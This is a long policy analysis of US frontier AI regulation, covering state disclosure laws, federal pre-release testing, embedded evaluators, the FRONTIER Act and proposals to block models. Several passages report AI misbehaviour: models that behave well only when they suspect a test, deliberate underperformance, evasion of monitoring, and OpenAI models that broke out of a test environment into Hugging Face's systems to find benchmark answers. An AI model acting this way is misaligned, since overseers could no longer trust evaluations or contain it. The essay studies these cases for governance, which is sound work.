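After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of AI experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to CSIS's summary, the report treats transparency as a way to enable research on frontier safety. It also proposes that independent experts evaluate models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, then expanded SB 53 along the lines of the report. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, which took out much of the verification.

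Disclosure places little burden on the largest developers because they were already doing much of it. They had published safety frameworks voluntarily, and under SB 53 the "system card" that a company usually issues with a new model can serve as its transparency report. No official has to approve anything, so the law does not delay a release. According to SB 53's findings, voluntary publication was not enough because some developers reported too little or inconsistently.

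The disclosed information can help legislators write better rules. If three companies publish the point at which they consider a model dangerous and a fourth does not, a later law can require all four to set one. If incident reports show that models often evade a particular kind of monitoring, a regulator can stop accepting that monitoring as a safeguard. Without these disclosures, a legislature would have to guess what good practice looks like or ask the companies privately.

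Amodei gives much the same account of why Anthropic supported only transparency in 2025. He argues that nobody knew what form the risks would take, so the best plan was to gather evidence first and then write laws aimed at the risks that proved most serious. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and later SB 315.

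Amodei's second reason is political. Few policymakers would have accepted more at the time, and he writes that measures like transparency laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Someone persuaded by the first reason thought disclosure was the right policy for that stage, while someone persuaded only by the second always thought it too weak. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to like a law that made its competitors publish what it already published, though this does not make either argument wrong.

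### Do companies reveal what matters?

Critics object that a developer writes its own framework, sets its own danger thresholds and runs its own tests. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for any, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

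Supporters reply that publishing a weak framework makes it easier to criticise and lets researchers compare it with those of other companies. Outsiders can spot a visible flaw, such as a missing test for biological risk, but they would struggle to tell whether a company ran the right test carelessly, because a summary of the result will look much the same either way. Outside audits could find some of these errors, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028.

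### Can disclosure prevent harm?

None of the state laws lets an official delay or withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement doesn't have to cover how safe their models are. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and New York requires much the same.

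Disclosure can still change what a company does. A developer that must publish an alarming test result may fix the problem first, to avoid frightening customers or giving evidence to someone who later sues. How well this works depends on how much the company fears embarrassment compared with losing its lead. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it next month may publish the bad result and release the model anyway.

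### Which incidents go unreported?

A more damaging objection is that the laws fail to collect some of the most useful evidence. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (September 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake.

SB 53's definitions leave gaps in what developers must report. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers, its developer has to report this only if the harm is catastrophic, someone is hurt, or the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The law requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only once it leads to death or injury, even if the thief is a foreign government and the model is one of the world's most capable. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also includes weight thefts that lead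 to property damage.

A narrow definition has some advantages. Frontier models make many small errors, and an office that received a report of each one might miss the serious ones. Companies might also write vaguer reports if they had to file thousands. But the main argument for these laws is that they produce evidence for better rules, and near misses are good evidence. A break-in that hurt nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that shuts down a hospital. Legislators could add thefts of model weights and unauthorised break-ins to the definition without requiring reports of every small error.

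The public will also learn little from the incidents that do qualify. The states keep individual reports confidential and publish yearly summaries that do not name the companies. That protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents customers and researchers from judging which developer has the worst record.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, but so far the laws are fairly consistent. The ten subjects a safety framework must cover are nearly identical in all three states, as are the definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the 2026 amendments as bringing New York closer to California. A developer can write one framework for all three states and meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within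 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It will still have to file the same information with three offices, pay fees in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor for Illinois. These requirements add work and expense, but complying with one state's law does not force a company to break another's.

Each state can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, although Illinois would require the federal rules to include comparable audits as well. Supporters of the Illinois law hope the states will set a national standard. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A conflict could still arise if another state copied the structure of these laws but changed the definitions.

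### Why compute thresholds go out of date

All these duties depend on a definition of who is covered, and a training-compute threshold goes out of date in two ways.

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models over time, and many of the later ones will be ordinary products, no longer near the frontier, when they are released. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. The states' revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but every company above the compute threshold must still publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

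The same threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. An ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027. That is half the threshold, so a model trained in 2027 could have the ability without being covered.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But the definition does not count the computation a model uses to work through a customer's problem, even though some models do much better when they run for longer. It also does not mention the computation used to build a "teacher" model. A developer might use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 10²⁵, a tenth of the threshold, to train a small one to imitate its answers. This technique, called distillation, could give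 the small model much of the large one's ability. The developer would still be a frontier developer because of the large model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the small one or report incidents that involved only that model.

Governments can revise their thresholds, though slowly. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature must then pass any change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The EU can act faster in individual cases, because officials can designate a smaller model as posing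 a systemic risk.

### Regulating the company instead

The alternative is to cover a company because of its size or spending and apply the rules to all its relevant activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie paper, with a sample threshold of $1 billion a year in frontier research and development. A spending test keeps working when developers change methods, because it includes money spent on pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation or running models for longer. This approach also covers dangers that no single model causes, such as careless security, and a company knows whether the law applies before it trains anything.

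Spending is a better measure than revenue for deciding which developers the laws should cover. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and use its models only for its own research. Under the state laws, it would have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer, so it would not have to adopt a safety framework or send the state its assessments of internal risk. Yet rapid automated research inside a company is one of the dangers that people who expect transformative AI soon fear most.

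A company-based rule has its own gaps. A small firm might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying techniques that a larger firm discovered, and the rule wouldn't cover the small firm until its spending grew. SB 53 has a similar weakness, and its findings state that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. A large firm might also dispute which of its engineers work on "frontier" research. A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date, because AI companies spend more every year.

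It makes sense for disclosure rules to cover companies, because a safety framework describes how an organisation behaves, and requiring one from a company that turns out to be harmless wastes little effort. SB 53 already takes this approach in its whistleblower protection, which covers warnings about any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including models below the compute threshold. A rule requiring tests before release would still need a way to choose which models to test. A legislature could identify companies by their spending, then choose among their models by computation or the results of quick tests.

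### Why short timelines make disclosure look too weak

Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s can support disclosure as a low-burden way to learn. Officials would have years to read the reports, fix the definitions and add stronger rules if the evidence supported them. Someone who expected transformative AI by 2028 could also have supported SB 53 in 2025, because the bill could pass quickly and a stronger one had just failed.

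People with short and long AI timelines disagree about what happens after disclosure, because turning disclosures into new rules takes time. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. If it revealed a serious problem and the legislature moved as fast as it did with SB 53, which took about a year from introduction to taking effect, new rules would start in early 2028. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the first rules based on California's disclosures might take effect after the most important changes had begun. Someone with a twenty-year timeline would expect time to revise the rules many times.

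Amodei now says that transparency is insufficient and that governments should adopt binding rules, including mandatory outside testing and a power to block unsafe models. He worries that even the measures policymakers are considering are at least a year behind the technology. He also changed his mind because he thinks the evidence that disclosure was supposed to provide already exists, above all in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Someone who expects transformative AI decades from now could accept that evidence and also want stronger rules against AI-assisted hacking, because the models that pose this risk already exist.

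## Who should test the models and inspect the companies?

Under a disclosure law, a frontier developer tests its own models and reports on its own conduct. Outside evaluation gives some of that work to people the company does not employ. By December 2026, the United States had three voluntary arrangements for this. Federal officials could examine models before release, outside researchers had access to the inner workings of Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies had agreed to hire safety auditors under an accord with the White House. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed evaluators.

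### What an outside evaluation involves

A company can hire an evaluator itself or pick one from a list of licensed firms, or a government can send its own staff. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the company.

The next step is to decide how much access the evaluator gets. With the least access, the evaluator uses the model over the internet, as a customer would. This shows whether the safeguards stop an ordinary user, but not what a thief could do with the model after removing them. Testing that requires a version without safeguards. To learn how the model behaves in everyday use, the evaluator also needs records of the work the model does inside the company and a chance to question the staff who use it.

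The tests depend on the risk. To measure hacking ability, evaluators might build a copy of a firm's network, tell the model to steal a file from it and count how often it succeeds. They give it good tools and many attempts, because a model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with another. To test safeguards, they try to trick the model into helping with a weapon. To look for signs that people could lose control of the model, they might set a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and see whether it stops. Inspecting the company is closer to an ordinary audit. The inspector checks, for example, whether staff ran the tests promised in its safety framework, and who can copy the model's weights.

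After testing a model, the evaluator writes a report. A company that sees the draft first may press for softer wording, and customers and other researchers cannot check a report that goes only to officials. A bad result may lead the company to repair the model or hold it back, but in a voluntary scheme the company usually decides whether to do either.

### Government testing before release

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the main federal process. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and officials had until 1 August to design the details, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Latham & Watkins. The order is mostly about computer security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic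 asset and a new means of attack.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models the process covers. The NSA runs classified tests for this purpose (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to what the law firm Pillsbury calls "other trusted partners", who use their early access to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The public may not get the model until some time after the partners do. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed the government 90 days.

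The order encourages developers to provide early access but does not require it, and it expressly disclaims any intention to create a compulsory licence or permit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In practice, the process may be less voluntary. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases, and a company that wants government contracts may be reluctant to refuse an official request.

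Government testers have some advantages. The NSA knows things about hacking that no private evaluator is allowed to know, and it does not depend on the developer for its income. The government also had some practice testing models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

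But a test for hacking ability cannot show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether the developer can control the model. The 30-day review also comes late. By the time a model is ready for release, a company's staff may have used it for months, including to build its successor. The review is therefore useful for addressing concerns about a rushed public release, but much less so for concerns about automated research inside the company.

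### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator has continuing access, much like an employee's, and does not have to wait for a release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, the nonprofit whose estimate of Anthropic's progress later changed many forecasts. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

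OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. An agreed scope makes the work easier to divide, but an assessor who notices a problem outside that scope may have no right to pursue it.

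Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks all year. The comparison shows why continuing access helps, since a visiting auditor sees what the company has prepared, whereas a resident can notice that a team has stopped running a test, ask why, and come back the following week. Legally, though, bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Even with legal powers, examiners can miss things or become too sympathetic to the people they see every day, and resident examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

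Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement made in September, six companies are to hire auditors by the end of December. The accord is broader because it includes companies that had not voluntarily opened themselves to evaluators, but it is also looser. A company can hire an auditor by the deadline and still give that auditor very little to look at, and it would not violate any law by breaking its promise.

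| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Who chooses the evaluator | Legally binding? | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials, led by the NSA | The government | No | Design due August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic; four groups at OpenAI | The company | No law requires it | October and November 2026 |
| White House accord | Outside safety auditors | The company | No | Hiring due by the end of December 2026 |
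| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | The company, from a licensed list | Yes, if Congress passes it | Probably two years or more after enactment |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors developed it over seven weeks from a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Capitol Releases quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted changes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), several sponsors stress that the heavier duties fall on a handful of companies. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill imperfect but wanted something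 that could pass.

The bill has three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on internal risks, normally every three months |
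| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The second tier covers some laboratories that the state laws miss, because its threshold of $50 million over three years is far below the state laws' $500 million. It would still miss a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep ordinary companies out as computing gets cheaper, but the Under Secretary could not lower them to cover dangerous models that better methods produce with less computation.

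#### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to alert the police or a similar agency if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines match New York's and Illinois's, but the bill defines an incident more broadly. It includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whereas the state laws count the theft of weights only after someone is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company and a regulator might disagree about whether it includes a model that got out of a test environment without doing damage.

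Members of the public could report incidents too, though the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports from developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the law itself. An engineer could presumably use the public channel to report a stolen model, but not that the company had ignored its safety framework.

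#### Two kinds of audit

In the yearly compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have relevant expertise and may see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, though the developer can forbid copying or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. On its own, this audit would let a company pass by following a weak framework. The bill reduces that problem by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

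A licensed "independent verification organisation" would assess very large developers and judge the harder question of whether their precautions are good enough. The assessment would have to cover models that only the company's own staff use. To get a licence, an organisation must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must withdraw the licence if the organisation loses its independence or if technical change makes its methods obsolete.

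The bill defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Safety testers are not usually asked to make this comparison. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $2 trillion catastrophe passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. Two evaluators could agree about every test result, yet one might put the chance at 0.1 per cent and approve the model while the other puts it at 5 per cent and rejects it. Tests measure what a model can do and how it behaves in a trial, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the model and how well society defends itself. The standard also lets a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one, which is defensible in principle but gives developers a reason to estimate benefits generously.

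The evaluator must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the evaluator has seven more days to judge whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must say so within seven days. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order, using a power described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

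#### What happens after a bad report

A company that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is much more than a company would usually owe under the state laws, but under 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

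The consequences are less clear if the company met every deadline but its corrections were inadequate. The July text requires the company to describe its plans and publish the evaluator's findings, but does not plainly make failure to correct the fault a violation. The emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is present or impending, so a serious fault that might cause harm in two years could escape both provisions. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap by regulation, because the licensing rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

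In early September 2026, Trahan's bill was still with the two House committees that had received it in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November she released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Can a company's auditor be independent of it?

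Financial markets have had trouble with evaluators who depend on the firms they judge. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them, and the agencies gave the highest grade to many securities that later collapsed. An AI developer that can choose among several evaluators could similarly pick the most lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Licensed evaluators must disclose where their money comes from. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless they had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

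The threat of losing a licence may still be too remote to deter leniency. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $20 million a year and thinks a harsh report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing it. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $6 million. If the evaluator sees a 1 per cent chance of losing its licence for being lenient, the licence would have to be worth $600 million for the two risks to balance. These numbers are invented, but catastrophes are supposed to be rare, so evaluators will usually think they are unlikely to be penalised for missing one.

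The bill would also protect a licensed evaluator from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The argument for this protection is that few organisations would assess a dangerous model if one mistake could bankrupt them. The drawback is that evaluators would not risk damages for careless work, so keeping them honest would depend almost entirely on the licence.

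A simpler remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. Officials could assign an evaluator to each developer and pay the evaluator from a charge on the whole industry. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary demand another assessment to check an earlier one, so a lenient evaluator might be exposed. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, prefers a competitive market. Competition might produce better tests, but if companies choose their evaluators, they may prefer quick and undemanding ones.

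An embedded evaluator that takes no fee from a laboratory may still avoid antagonising it if the evaluator needs access for its research. Anthropic's agreement not to veto METR's reports helps, because METR can publish bad news without permission. The right to redact is harder to judge from outside. Under the FRONTIER Act, state and federal officials could challenge a redaction in an assessment report, and the Under Secretary could read the original and decide whether the company had redacted too much.

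### There are not many evaluators

A good evaluator of frontier models has to understand both the models and the danger, whether that is hacking, biology or deception by an AI. AI companies compete with evaluators for the few people who understand both, and can pay them more. METR is among the assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the companies trust few organisations with this work. A flaw in METR's methods could therefore affect what people know about two of the leading developers at once.

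A strict rule on independence makes the shortage of experts worse. Many of the people who best understand a frontier laboratory have worked in one, and some still own shares in it. Excluding them would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but also much of the expertise.

The FRONTIER Act lets evaluators subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so a firm that is good at software security could hire biologists for one part of an assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough independent evaluators. Companies would have to hire an evaluator only from a year after the first licence goes to one with room for a client. This spares them an obligation they cannot meet, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators would delay inspections.

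The new regulator would need experts as well, because the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for licences and safety frameworks within six months, then judge whether each applicant's tests were adequate. The Under Secretary's office does not yet exist, and the summary of the bill's nine sections mentions no budget or staff for it. The fees on developers cover only the cost of running the register.

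### How much should stay secret?

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government worried about. Developers also have trade secrets, and a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do so. The industry raised similar concerns about the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a critic of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

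But the federal government keeps confidential both its tests and the framework under which officials review models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing companies alike, or whether it held a model back because of a test result or for some other reason. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the kinds of risk covered without revealing any test questions.

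Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could obtain the full assessment report, while the public would get a redacted version with a reason for each redaction. Assessment reports held by the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would depend on the company's version. This seems a reasonable compromise if the officials who read the full reports are competent and willing to act, because outsiders would have trouble detecting a serious problem that the company had redacted and the Under Secretary had ignored.

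More access also creates more opportunities for a model to escape or be stolen. Evaluators often need the version without safeguards, and they may run it in a test environment with an undiscovered security flaw. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such rules would need to apply to evaluators as well as developers.

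### What tests cannot show

A test that finds a dangerous ability is better evidence than one that finds nothing. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network can clearly do so, but one that fails might still be able to. The evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have deliberately underperformed.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even with a cooperative model. If evaluators run 1,000 independent trials and see no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. (This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.) At that rate, a product that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times. To show that the rate was below one in a million, evaluators would need around three million clean trials.

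A model that suspects it is being tested creates a worse problem, because running more trials does not solve it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a recent model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation. If a model misbehaves in one real task out of ten but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 95 per cent of trials, evaluators will see it misbehave in only one trial out of 200. They would underestimate the true rate by a factor of 20, and repeating the trials would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

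A model that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules just as well in actual use, but a good test result doesn't show whether it will. A pass is therefore less informative to officials than it used to be, which weakens any system that relies on a short examination before release, including the federal 30-day review. This matters most for tests of a model's behaviour and somewhat less for tests of its abilities, where a success still proves that the model has the ability.

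Evaluators have some ways round a model's ability to recognise tests. They can make tests more realistic, or study the numbers inside the model while it works for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also examine records of real tasks, where the model had less evidence that it was being tested. This last method requires access inside the company, which may be the best technical argument for embedded evaluators. They could read how the model behaved last month while writing code for the company's own engineers, whereas an outside tester with 30 days of access to the model can only create more tests.

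### How soon each arrangement could work

Embedded access can begin within weeks, because it requires only an agreement, some security checks and a few people. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress less than a month after Anthropic announced that METR staff had access, although their access began before the announcement. The federal review took longer to set up, as the order allowed two months for designing it.

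A licensed profession would take much longer to set up. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the incident-reporting channel and licensing rules would be due around the end of that year, and safety frameworks and compliance audits in July 2028. If the first suitable evaluator received its licence six months after the rules appeared, the largest developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one. Their first assessment reports might not arrive until the end of 2029.

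A person who expects transformative AI in the 2040s can accept that schedule. The early assessments would probably be clumsy, but evaluators would have more than a decade to improve their methods, train staff and learn which findings predicted actual problems. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 would see the assessments as starting about two years too late. That person has good reason to want embedded evaluators now, even if the evaluators have weak legal rights.

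Congress could shorten the wait by making access compulsory first and requiring evaluators to prove later that they can judge whether a company is safe enough. The delay comes from writing the standards for that judgement. A law could give a few qualified organisations the right to enter the largest laboratories, read internal records and report to officials within a couple of months, then add licences and formal assessments later. The first evaluators would have less guidance and might make mistakes, but their experience could inform the licensing rules, and a developer could no longer end their access when it disliked a report.

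## Should a government be able to block a model?

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but under the voluntary arrangements of 2026 the company usually decides what to do about it. An approval regime gives that decision to a government. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it releases a model. Under a looser regime, the developer can release the model unless officials object, and officials can order it withdrawn afterwards. Congress had enacted neither by December 2026. In June, however, the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to take two models offline for nearly three weeks. American officials therefore already have something like a blocking power, but without the standards and appeals that a purpose-built law would contain.

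### How an approval regime works

The trigger is the event that allows officials to act, such as a planned release, a bad test result or an accident, and its wording matters a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a benchmark. Days later, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything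 that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, so the accident that the sponsors cited would apparently not have triggered the emergency power.

The law also has to define how safe a model must be. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both set a standard without giving a number. The framework's standard is whether a model poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe after counting its safeguards, and the Act's is whether the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk.

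Even when everyone agrees about a model's test results, the burden of proof can decide whether it is released. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model is seriously dangerous at 10 per cent. The developer can release it if officials must show that it is more likely dangerous than not, but can't if the developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safe.

A technical agency, a cabinet secretary or a judge could decide whether to block a model. If officials need a judge's approval first, the company has some protection from a hasty order, but the model stays in use while the case goes on. If the company can appeal only after the order takes effect, its customers lose the model at once, and the company may lose months of sales even if it wins.

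Some proposals cover internal use as well as public release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before developers use them internally or release them. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make a large developer explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but would ordinarily leave that decision to the developer.

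### Anthropic's proposal

Amodei argued for a blocking power in June 2026, in an essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs and can later ground aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test frontier models for the four risks that Anthropic names, including cyberattacks and automated AI research. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

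The framework from Anthropic suggests four grounds on which an agency could act:

- The developer has not completed and published the required tests and reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

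Three of these concern missing or poor evidence, so a developer could lose the right to release new models before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the fault and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also lists options that legislators could combine to protect companies from political favouritism. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy. In an emergency it could get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast judicial review. It could act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own estimate of the risk. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

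Preventing the agency from using its own judgement would make favouritism harder but leave the most difficult decision to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator finds no significant risk, and intelligence officers then learn that a terrorist group is using the model to make a pathogen. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's rule, the agency could do nothing until the company or an evaluator changed its assessment.

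OpenAI had published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes an earlier attempt at compulsory federal testing, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. The bill would have put the Energy Department in charge of reviewing the most powerful models and fined companies at least $1 million a day if they did not comply.

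### Mythos Preview as evidence

Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview as his main evidence that disclosure was no longer enough. His company says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Supporters of a blocking power, who had previously had to argue from what future models might do, could now point to an existing model that criminals might have used against banks and hospitals if its developer had released it carelessly.

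Mythos Preview is good evidence that a private company can acquire an ability of national importance before any law gives the government a say in its release. It is weaker evidence that the government must be able to block releases, because Anthropic held the model back voluntarily. The case for a blocking power also depends on the premise that another developer with a similar model might be less careful, which is plausible because a company that is short of money or losing customers has a strong reason to release its best model quickly.

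The model's hacking ability is also weak evidence about whether tests for biological weapons or loss of control are good enough to justify blocking a model. Amodei thinks AI may later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than those he proposed in June.

### The government blocks two models

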